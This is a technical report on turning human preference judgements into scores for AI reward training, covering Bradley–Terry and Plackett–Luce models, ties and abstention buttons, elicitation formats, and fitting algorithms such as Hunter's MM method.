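# Turning choices among several options into rankings and rewards: Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce, ties and abstentions

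## Background: from choices to scores

A developer is training a chat assistant to give responses that people like. The developer gives it a prompt, such as a request to explain inflation to a twelve-year-old, and collects three responses, A, B and C. People then pick the response they like best. Some pick A, some pick B and a few pick C. The usual training methods need a number for each response, higher for better ones, so the developer has to convert the picks into numbers.

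Statisticians, psychologists and economists have worked on this problem for about a century, mostly without AI in mind. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications to chess, wine tasting, journal citations, animal behaviour, educational assessment and, more recently, language models. In this report, an *option* is one of the things people judge, here a response. A *choice set* is the group of options a judge sees together in one question. In the example it is {A, B, C}, or {A, B} if the developer shows only two.

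### Why people compare instead of rating

The developer could ask for the numbers directly by having each judge rate each response from 1 to 5, but people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements as both ratings and comparisons. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%, so a 3 from one annotator does not mean the same as a 3 from another. Comparisons brought individual annotators modestly closer to the group's consensus ranking, with rank correlations of 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Annotators still had different habits when comparing, and some never declared a tie while one did so in about a quarter of cases.

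*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller study. Eight participants judged how well captions fitted images, and they were faster and agreed with one another more when they compared than when they rated. To make the two methods comparable, the study converted each person's ratings into comparisons, leaving out pairs that the person had rated equally. Those pairs were presumably the hardest to judge, so leaving them out, if anything, gave ratings an advantage.

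Comparisons can give more accurate estimates than ratings, even though a rating from 0 to 100 carries far more detail than a single "A is better" and anyone can turn ratings into comparisons by sorting them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) both explain that ratings would always do at least as well if people made the same errors when comparing two things as when rating them separately. The experiments in the two papers contradict that assumption, and the 2014 paper reports that ratings were often much noisier per answer. It concludes that comparisons give the more accurate estimates when their noise is low enough, but not otherwise.

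Comparisons are noisier when the judge doesn't know the subject. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the example of someone who compares two pieces of code without understanding the syntax, and so judges them by style. Still, comparison has become the norm in AI training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's judgements of short video clips. They found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains and just as useful. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on relative judgements as common practice, with ratings often used as side information.

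### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way from comparisons to numbers starts by giving each option a positive number, its *worth*. The Bradley–Terry model then says that one option beats another with probability equal to its share of their combined worth:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A has worth 4 and B has worth 2, A beats B with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1, the ratio of their worths.

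Most people who fit the model work with the natural logarithm of the worth instead. This is the option's *score*, and in AI training its name is the reward. Here A has a score of log 4, about 1.39, and B has log 2, about 0.69. In terms of scores the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives one half, and the gap of 0.69 between A and B gives two thirds again.

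One reason to choose the Bradley–Terry formula over others that turn two positive numbers into a probability is that it makes odds multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1, and B beats a third response, C, at 2 to 1, then under the model A must beat C at 4 to 1. The statistician I. J. Good took this property as his starting requirement in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues show how the formula follows from it. The property lets a developer predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made, but it is also an assumption about judges, whose actual choices may not fit it.

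### Larger choice sets and the independence assumption

Luce's choice rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to any number. The probability that a judge picks an option is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options in the set. If responses A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, the total is 7, so the judge picks A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7.

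| Option | Worth | Score | Chosen from {A, B} | Chosen from {B, C} | Chosen from {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.39 | 2/3 | – | 4/7 |
| B | 2 | 0.69 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1/3 | 1/7 |

Adding C to the pair {A, B} lowers the probabilities of both A and B but leaves the odds between them at 2 to 1. Their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 without C, and 4/7 and 2/7 with it. The assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, writes it as an equality of two products. The probability of picking A from the pair times the probability of picking B from the larger set must equal the probability of picking B from the pair times the probability of picking A from the larger set. Here, 2/3 × 2/7 and 1/3 × 4/7 both equal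 4/21.

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, took a version of this independence as an axiom and derived the worths from it, the reverse of the order used here. If choices obey the axiom in every choice set, then one list of worths reproduces all the choice probabilities, and the list is unique apart from a common multiplier. IIA therefore lets a developer pool answers from pairs, triples and larger sets and summarise each response by a single number. Real choices sometimes violate IIA, and the fitted score of a response then depends partly on which other responses judges saw with it.

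### Scores with noise

Luce's rule can also be derived from a model of how a judge might choose. Each option has a fixed score. Each time a judge looks at a choice set, the model adds a random disturbance to each option's score, and the judge picks the option with the highest total. Economists call this a random-utility model. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Luce's rule.

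The proof starts from the fact that a standard Gumbel disturbance falls below a value x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Adding the score shifts the distribution, so the total for option i falls below x with probability exp(−w(i)·exp(−x)), where w(i) is the option's worth. Because the disturbances are independent, the probability that every other option's total is below x is the product of such terms, which adds up the other worths in the exponent. Multiplying this product by the density of option i's own total and integrating over x gives w(i) divided by the sum of all the worths.

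For a wide range of underlying distributions, the Gumbel distribution arises as the limit when taking the largest of many independent random influences, much as the normal distribution arises when averaging them. Normal disturbances lead to a different model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. For pairs, the choice between the two models hardly matters in practice. Hamilton and colleagues and *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) both describe the difference as very small.

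This reading also gives the scores a unit, set by the spread of the disturbance. A standard Gumbel disturbance has a standard deviation of about 1.28, nearly twice the gap of 0.69 between A and B, so the weaker response still wins a third of the time. The disturbance may represent one judge's inconsistency or disagreement between judges whose tastes are stable but different. The formula is the same in both cases, which makes the model easier to fit but the scores harder to interpret.

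As the gap between two scores grows, the predicted chance that someone picks the lower-scored option approaches zero. That is hard to believe, because people misread and misclick even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

### What the data leave open

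Choices determine the differences between scores but not their zero point. If all three worths are multiplied by ten, to 40, 20 and 10, A still beats B with probability 40/60, and every other probability in the table is unchanged. Multiplying the worths by ten adds log 10, about 2.30, to each score, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Adding any other constant to every score also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

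The size of the differences between scores does affect the predictions. Doubling every score squares every worth, from 4, 2 and 1 to 16, 4 and 1, and A then beats B four times in five instead of two times in three. The order is the same, but with enough data we could tell the two versions apart.

To fix the scores, an analyst adopts a convention, such as giving one option a score of 0 or making the scores average 0. Under the averaging convention, A, B and C have scores of about 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The signs don't show whether an explanation of inflation is good or bad, and all three could be wrong. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternatives shown, not correct.

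In AI training, the scores can be shifted even more freely, because judges normally compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state formally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so each prompt in effect has its own zero point. If a response about inflation scores 2 and a poem about a goldfish, written in response to a different prompt, scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to think the response about inflation is better.

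### Origins

Thurstone published his model of noisy comparison in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate players in chess tournaments, published what is now called the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 (some bibliographies date the paper to 1928). It attracted little notice, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. Luce's axiom followed in 1959. According to the economist Train, A. A. J. Marley linked Luce's formula to random utility by showing that extreme-value noise, the family that includes the Gumbel distribution, yields the formula, and Daniel McFadden completed the analysis in 1974. In 1975, Robin Plackett published a model that treats a whole ranking as a series of picks by Luce's rule from a shrinking choice set.

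### Reward models and direct preference optimization

All of these models, in their basic form, produce a table with one score for each option that somebody has judged. That suits a chess federation, whose players come back for more games. It is of little use to the developer of a chat assistant, who will have a new prompt and new responses a moment later. A *reward model* replaces the table with a neural network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores, gives high probability to the judgements people actually made. For a pair in which the judge chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss to minimise is

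loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward margin*. If the network gives the chosen response a margin of 0.69, it has assigned a probability of 2/3 to the judge's choice, and the loss is about 0.41. If the judge had chosen the other response, the loss would have been about 1.10. Training pushes on the margin in proportion to the probability the network gave to the response the judge did not choose, so confident mistakes change the scores most and pairs the network already gets right barely change them.

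The same network parameters score every response, so what the network learns from one prompt can carry over to others. Christiano and colleagues relied on this heavily. People compared clips covering less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and the reward network scored the rest. How well the scores carry over has to be tested, because it can't be worked out from the formula. According to Lambert, developers most often train on the comparisons for only one pass, to avoid overfitting, and preference data work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related model.

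*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same pairwise loss, but replaces r(x, y) with a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives the response to the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. This substitution depends on the free zero point of the reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, the full expression for the reward has another term that takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

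## Choosing what to ask the judges

Reward models and DPO usually train on pairs of responses, but the developer doesn't have to ask judges to compare pairs. Judges can look at four responses at once and pick a favourite, rank them all or do something in between, and the developer can derive pairs from their answers. The format affects how much the developer learns from each answer, how much judges have to read and whether they can say they have no preference.

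### The main formats

Suppose the developer adds a fourth explanation of inflation, D, and a judge prefers the four in the order A, B, C, D. If the judge sees only A and B and picks A, the developer learns one pairwise relation, A over B.

If the judge sees four options, A, B, C and D, and picks A as the best, the developer learns that A beats B, C and D. Picking the best of K options reveals K − 1 pairwise relations, one for each losing option, but not how the losing options compare with each other. A full ranking reveals all K(K − 1)/2 relations, which is six for four options, but the judge then has to put B above C or C above B even if they seem equally good.

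Asking for only the top few is a compromise. If the judge names the top m of K options in order, the answer gives mK − m(m + 1)/2 relations. Naming the top two of four in order gives five relations, with only the order of C and D missing. Naming the top two without ordering them gives four.

In *best–worst scaling*, which Jordan Louviere devised in 1987, the judge picks the best and the worst of K options. The best beats K − 1 others and the worst loses to K − 1 others, but both counts include the best beating the worst, so the answer gives 2K − 3 pairwise relations. With four options, that is five of the six relations, and only the order of the middle two is missing. The share falls as the set grows, to seven of ten for five options and 17 of 45 for ten. Judges can reach the same answer in different ways, such as choosing the best first, choosing the worst first or looking for the two options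 furthest apart. The way they choose matters when fitting a model, so some researchers set the order by asking for the best and then for the worst of the rest.

In a graded pair, the judge says how much better the winner is, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Each answer gives one relation and its rough strength, but the extra detail makes the judge's task harder. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had an automated judge compare responses on a five-point scale but gave its human annotators only "A wins", "tie" and "B wins", to keep their task simple.

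### Why the counts overstate the information

By these counts, one ranking of four responses gives as much information as six questions about pairs. In practice it gives less, because all six relations come from one judge's reading. A judge who misreads A can get up to three relations wrong, and a judge who favors long responses may bias all six. If six people judge one pair each, one person's mistake affects only one relation.

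The relations in a ranking also depend on one another. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so that third relation adds no information. Six separate questions about pairs have 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers, but there are only 24 ways to rank four options, so a ranking carries at most as much information as log₂ 24, or about 4.6, yes-or-no answers. Picking the best of four reveals three relations but has only four possible answers, so it carries at most as much information as two yes-or-no answers.

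The 40 sets of answers that a ranking rules out all contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Asking about each pair separately can reveal such a cycle, whereas asking for a ranking forces the judge to settle on an order.

Ranking saves reading, since a judge reads four responses to rank them but is shown twelve when asked about all six pairs separately. For larger sets, the developer can ask about fewer pairs by using a sorting algorithm, which chooses each new pair based on the judge's earlier answers. *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) puts the number of comparisons at roughly n log n for n options. For 20 options, that is about 86 (using the logarithm to base 2), instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. Sorting also concentrates the questions on options of similar quality, where judges are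 least consistent.

Single comparisons can be quicker than rubric scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of work and 4.73 minutes to score with a rubric.

### Buttons for not choosing

All of these formats except the graded pair assume that the judge has a preference to report. Many interfaces add buttons for judges who don't. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models and vote. Visitors can keep chatting until they find a winner before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

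Visitors often choose "tie" or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%, so more than a third of the votes named no winner.

Chiang and colleagues describe both the tie and "both are bad" buttons as being for people who are unsure, but the two votes involve different judgements. A visitor who calls a tie compares the two responses with each other, while one who calls both bad compares them with a personal standard, which can change. On pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend either. The rise in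 "both are bad" votes also appeared among voters who came back over a month or more (identified by network address, so one "voter" may be several people), and it persisted when the study controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. A "both are bad" vote from 2023 therefore doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2024, even though the comparative votes seem to have kept their meaning.

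The button also discards any preference between the two responses. A visitor who finds two explanations of inflation unacceptable may still think A is less wrong than B, but Arena has no way to record that. A developer can capture both judgments by asking separately which response is better and whether that response is good enough.

People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people judged the same 150 pairs and called ties on 38.7%, 34.0% and 46.7% of them. Still, ties depend partly on how closely matched the options are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models with many Arena votes, rising to 21.1% where the two models were nearly even.

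Arena has no "cannot compare" button, so someone who can't read code but is asked to judge two programs must guess, leave or press a button that means something else. Some studies offer this option but combine it with another. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators one label for "both bad / cannot judge", so the label alone doesn't show whether the responses were bad or the annotator couldn't judge them.

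A click on "skip" is even harder to interpret, because the judge may be bored, unqualified or torn. Dhar (1997) argued that consumers put off a choice more often when the options are close in attractiveness. If judges do the same, some skips are near-ties, and deleting them removes close pairs from the data and makes the remaining differences look too large.

Adding a "no choice" option may change even the answers of people who don't use it. Parker and Schrift argue in *Rejectable Choice Sets* (2011) that its presence can alter which product consumers pick. A developer who adds or removes this option partway through a project should therefore be careful about pooling answers from before and after the change.

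### Whether to force a choice

The alternative is to leave these buttons out and tell undecided judges to guess. Judges then have to pick a winner for every pair, including the hard ones. A judge who leans very slightly towards A will pick A a little more than half the time, and the leaning will show over many answers.

Research on image quality gives some support to this argument. *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) found that observers who had to choose picked uncompressed images over compressed ones 66.8% of the time, and that a rating scale was significantly worse at detecting such small differences. Mantiuk and colleagues compared forced choice with two rating methods and a graded comparison that included a "no difference" option. Forced choice gave the least variable measurements and took the least time, although only 11 observers completed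 the pairwise experiments.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score responses separately from 0 to 100, and about two thirds of pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, with a tie still allowed, it called a tie on only 3.9% of pairs. For 3,662 pairs that had tied on separate scores, a reference judgement favoured one response. GPT-5's direct comparison named a winner on almost all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Many of the original ties came from coarse scoring, so a tie doesn't prove that a judge sees no difference. People may not behave like GPT-5, though.

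The case against forcing a choice is that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of training methods that includes reward models. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that some people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions again later. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically. In the position paper's notation, a judge's preference between two responses is 0, 1 or absent, but a forced choice can only be recorded as 0 or 1.

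Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in AI training data using PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 100. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 136 had ratings that differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including a case in which one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

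This evidence bears only indirectly on forced choice. PRISM's annotators gave ratings instead of choosing between two responses, and the study didn't test what happens when annotators can decline to answer. The 25 cases also come from a group selected for inconsistency, and the researchers classified them using their own judgment of which exchanges could plausibly give rise to a preference. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry most about ambiguous questions and questions about values.

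A direct test requires the same people to answer both kinds of question. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (2023), Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues ran such a test with 254 online workers and analysed the answers of 235. Each worker saw 40 pairs of dot images with a "not sure" button and 40 without, in random order, and tried to pick the image with more dots. In each pair, one image had 300 dots and the other had between 302 and 340, so every question had a right answer.

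| | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 6,695 | 2,637 | – |
| "Not sure" allowed | 6,092 | 2,309 | 931 |

Taking away the button added 603 right answers and 328 wrong ones. About 65% of the extra answers were right, which suggests that people who say they aren't sure often know something. But this is fairly weak evidence, because only about 137 more answers were right than an even split would give, and the two rounds used different images.

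The "not sure" button helped on other measures. When Jenadeleh and colleagues counted each use of it as half right and half wrong, the answers fitted their statistical model better and agreed more closely with the true order of the images. Workers also reported slightly lower mental demand, with a median of 75 out of 100 against 77.5, although their overall workload scores didn't differ significantly. The threshold at which people noticed a difference rose from 25.2 to 27.1 extra dots, which is another reason not to pool answers from the two formats.

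It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI training, because a judge's choice between two explanations of inflation can't be checked against a correct answer the way a judgment about the number of dots can. A reasonable compromise is to allow a tie and then ask anyone who chooses it which way they lean. This records weak preferences without treating them as firm ones.

### Asking the same people again

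Asking judges the same question twice shows how reliable a single answer is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories on a five-point scale. One response in each pair was written with access to facts about the person, and the other was written without it. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

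| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If all the pairs were equally hard and the two answers were independent, 68% agreement would mean a judge picks their usual favourite about four times in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The remaining 24 comparisons may not all be reversals, because participants could also switch to "about the same".

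Strong preferences look more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but the gap could be chance because it rests on only 75 repeat comparisons from ten people. The study nonetheless kept only the "much better" answers for its reward model, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a preference. That is a lot of data to discard for such an uncertain distinction.

Averages can be stable even when individual answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. Averaging reduces random error, but a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for longer responses, will appear in both halves.

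Developers can build simple checks of this kind into the task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two responses were. It repeated some pairs later with the order reversed and included pairs of identical responses, to which people gave the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a forced-choice task, identical responses would also show whether judges favour the one on the left.

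### The formats compared

The table uses four options for every format that shows more than two. The column of yes-or-no answers gives the most information the developer can get from one answer. Real answers contain errors, so they provide less.

| Format | Pairwise relations | With four options | Yes-or-no answers, at most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, forced | 1 | – | 1 | Two responses to read for one relation; undecided judges must guess |
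| One pair, with "tie" | 1, or a tie | – | 1.6 | Fewer winners; judges differ in how often they call ties |
| Graded pair, five positions | 1, with a strength, or a tie | – | 2.3 | A harder question; "slightly" may mean little |
| Best of K | K − 1 | 3 | 2 | No order among the losers |
| Top m, in order | mK − m(m + 1)/2 | 5 if m = 2 | 3.6 | No order below the top m |
| Best and worst | 2K − 3 | 5 | 3.6 | Two decisions; no order in the middle |
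| Full ranking | K(K − 1)/2 | 6 | 4.6 | The most decisions; judges must order options that seem equal, and cycles stay hidden |

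## Fitting scores to choices and rankings

The developer has a set of answers, perhaps a mixture of single picks, rankings and pairwise choices, and wants one score for each response. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the answers people gave most probable. This requires a formula for the probability of each kind of answer. Luce's choice rule gives this probability for a single pick from a choice set of any size, and the Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to rankings.

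### The probability of a ranking

In the Plackett–Luce model, the judge picks the best option in the choice set by Luce's rule, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest by the same rule, and carries on until one option is left. Multiplying the probabilities of the picks gives the probability of the ranking. If we number the options 1 to K in the order the judge ranks them,

P(1, 2, …, K) = w(1)/(w(1) + … + w(K)) × w(2)/(w(2) + … + w(K)) × … × w(K−1)/(w(K−1) + w(K))

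The last option has no factor because it is the only one left. A ranking of K options therefore counts as K − 1 picks.

For the three explanations of inflation, with worths of 4, 2 and 1, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 | 2/3 | 40/105 | 38.1 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 | 1/3 | 20/105 | 19.0 |
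| B, A, C | 2/7 | 4/5 | 24/105 | 22.9 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 | 1/5 | 6/105 | 5.7 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 | 4/6 | 10/105 | 9.5 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 | 2/6 | 5/105 | 4.8 |

The most probable ranking always sorts the options by worth, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes. Here its probability is 38%, so most judges would give a different ranking even if the model were exactly right.

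In the table, A ranks above B in the first, second and fifth rows. Their probabilities add up to 70/105, or 2/3, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B when a judge sees only those two. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that this holds in general. If we delete some options from a Plackett–Luce ranking, the order of the others has the same probability as if the judge had never seen the deleted ones. A developer can therefore combine rankings of three responses with rankings of seven.

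The usual formula assumes that judges rank from the top down, and the probabilities can change if they work from the bottom up. Suppose the judge starts by removing the worst option, choosing each with probability proportional to 1 divided by its worth. With only two options, the probabilities are the same as before. With all three, C comes last with probability 1/(1/4 + 1/2 + 1), or 57%, compared with 61% in the table.

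### Answers that stop early

If a judge picks only the best of K options, the probability of that answer is the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula. If the judge names the top m in order, the probability is the product of the first m factors. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, write all these cases as one likelihood in which the number of options ranked can vary between answers.

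Suppose the fourth response, D, has a worth of 1, so the total is 8. A judge names A and then B as the top two with probability 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4. If the judge picks the top two without ordering them, we add the probability of naming B and then A, which is 2/8 × 4/6 = 1/6, for a total of 5/12. Similarly, for best–worst answers, we add up the probabilities of all rankings that put the judge's best option first and worst option last. The developer should never invent an order for options that the judge left unranked.

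### The log-likelihood

If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of all the picks. It is easier to work with its logarithm, a sum in which each pick contributes

s(chosen option) − log(sum of exp(s(j)) over every option j still available)

For a pair, this is the reward-model loss from earlier with the sign reversed.

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to one option's score is the number of times judges picked that option minus the number of times the model predicts they would. At the maximum, the two numbers are equal for every option. If judges picked B 40 times and the current scores predict 53, B's score is too high.

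The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If each option j's score changes at a constant rate d(j), the second derivative of each pick's contribution is minus the variance of d(j) across the available options, weighted by their current choice probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so this second derivative is never positive. It is zero only when the scores of all the options in the set change at the same rate. If comparisons link all the options, directly or through others, the log-likelihood is flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Hunter proves the same result with Hölder's inequality.

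The log-likelihood isn't concave in the worths, because minus the logarithm of a sum of worths is convex. The maximum is at the same fit whether the model is written in worths or in their logarithms, the scores. Concavity in the scores also doesn't carry over to a reward model, where the developer adjusts the parameters of a neural network that produces the scores.

### Hunter's algorithm

Setting all the slopes to zero gives one equation per option, but each equation contains the other options' worths, so there is generally no formula for the solution. Hunter's minorization–maximization (MM) algorithm finds it through repeated small calculations. For pairs, the algorithm is the same as Zermelo's original procedure.

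The difficult part of the log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the total worth of a choice set, which ties the options together. Hunter replaces this curve with the straight line that touches it at the current worths. The line never lies above the curve, because for any positive x and y

−log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y

with equality when x = y. The simplified function therefore equals the log-likelihood at the current worths and never exceeds it anywhere else, so any step that raises the simplified function must also raise the log-likelihood. It is easy to maximise, because each option's worth now appears in terms of its own. The procedure is:

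1. Give every option a worth of 1.
2. For each pick, add up the worths of the available options and take the reciprocal of the total.
3. For each option, add up these reciprocals over every pick in which it was available.
4. Divide the number of times judges picked the option by this sum to get its new worth.
5. Update all the worths and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

A ranking enters as its K − 1 picks, so an option counts as picked once in every ranking where it isn't last.

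Suppose the developer asks 100 people to pick the best of A, B and C. A gets 50 picks, B gets 30 and C gets 20. The developer also asks 40 people to compare only B and C, and 10 pick B while 30 pick C. Altogether, judges picked A 50 times, B 40 times and C 50 times.

With every worth set to 1, the worths sum to 3 in each three-way question and 2 in each pair. A was available in 100 three-way questions, so its sum of reciprocals is 100/3 and its new worth is 50 ÷ 33.3 = 1.5. B and C were also available in the 40 pairs, so their sum is 100/3 + 40/2 = 53.3. B's new worth is 40 ÷ 53.3 = 0.75 and C's is 50 ÷ 53.3 = 0.9375.

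| Round | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.594 | 0.726 | 0.908 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 1.614 | 0.721 | 0.902 | 2.24 |

The worths settle in the ratio 9 : 4 : 5. To check this, we can put 9, 4 and 5 through one more round. The totals are 18 for a three-way question and 9 for a pair. A gets 50 ÷ (100/18) = 9, B gets 40 ÷ (100/18 + 40/9) = 4 and C gets 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so the worths stay the same.

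### Why C finishes above B

C ranks above B even though B beat it by 30 picks to 20 in the three-way question. Because the model assumes IIA, it treats the 50 people who chose B or C there as if they had compared only those two. Adding their picks to the 40 actual comparisons of B with C gives 40 for B and 50 for C, hence the ratio of 4 to 5.

The order therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the developer asked, even if nobody changes their mind about the responses. With only 20 pairs, split 5 to 15, B and C would each have had 35 picks and the model would have scored them equally. With fewer pairs, split in the same ratio, B would have scored higher.

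The fitted model also describes these answers badly. It predicts about 22 three-way picks for B and 28 for C, but the actual counts were 30 and 20. For the pairs, it predicts about 18 and 22, but the actual counts were 10 and 30. If IIA held, a mismatch at least this large (chi-squared 11.0, one degree of freedom) would arise in fewer than one in a thousand datasets. The algorithm still converges smoothly, so the developer has to compare the predicted and actual counts to notice the problem.

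### Faster algorithms

The MM algorithm can need thousands of rounds when there are many options and few comparisons linking them. Newton's method needs fewer rounds, but each requires solving equations for all the options at once, and the method can fail. Hunter found that an unmodified version worked poorly on results from the 2002 NASCAR season.

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, estimate the worths by modelling a token that hops randomly between options. Each time a judge picks B from a set containing C, the rate of hops from C to B rises by 1 divided by the total worth of the set. At the maximum-likelihood solution, the long-run share of time the token spends on each option is proportional to that option's worth. The algorithm starts from equal worths, calculates these shares, uses them as the new worths and repeats.

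Each round of the algorithm takes longer than a round of MM, but it needs far fewer rounds. On 1.13 million comparisons of 16,187 YouTube videos, it took 12 rounds and about seven minutes, while MM took 8,680 rounds and more than six hours. On 5,000 rankings of sushi, where the comparisons linked almost every pair of options, both methods finished in about a second or less.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a method that is as simple as Zermelo's procedure but groups the terms differently. To update an option's worth, we add up the opponent's share of the combined worth over every win, then divide by the sum of 1/(combined worth) over every loss. With 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, this took an average of 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's procedure. The gain was smaller on Newman's real datasets without ties, between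 3.4 and 41 times. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the method to rankings and reports that the extended method needed roughly 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than the older procedure.

All these methods reach the same maximum-likelihood scores if they run for long enough, so the choice affects only computing time. This hardly matters with a handful of responses to each prompt, but it can matter for a large leaderboard, where a developer who stops MM too early may publish a ranking that was still changing. Waiting for the predicted probabilities to settle is safer than waiting for the log-likelihood to settle, because the log-likelihood can be almost flat while some scores are still changing.

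### When no finite solution exists

Suppose three people compare A with B and all of them pick A. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the model gives the three answers together a probability of 68%. A gap of 5 raises it to 98% and a gap of 10 to 99.99%. A larger gap always fits better, so no gap fits best.

This happens often in small datasets. If A has twice B's worth, three independent judges are unanimous a third of the time, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. It always happens when only one person ranks the responses, because the top response never loses.

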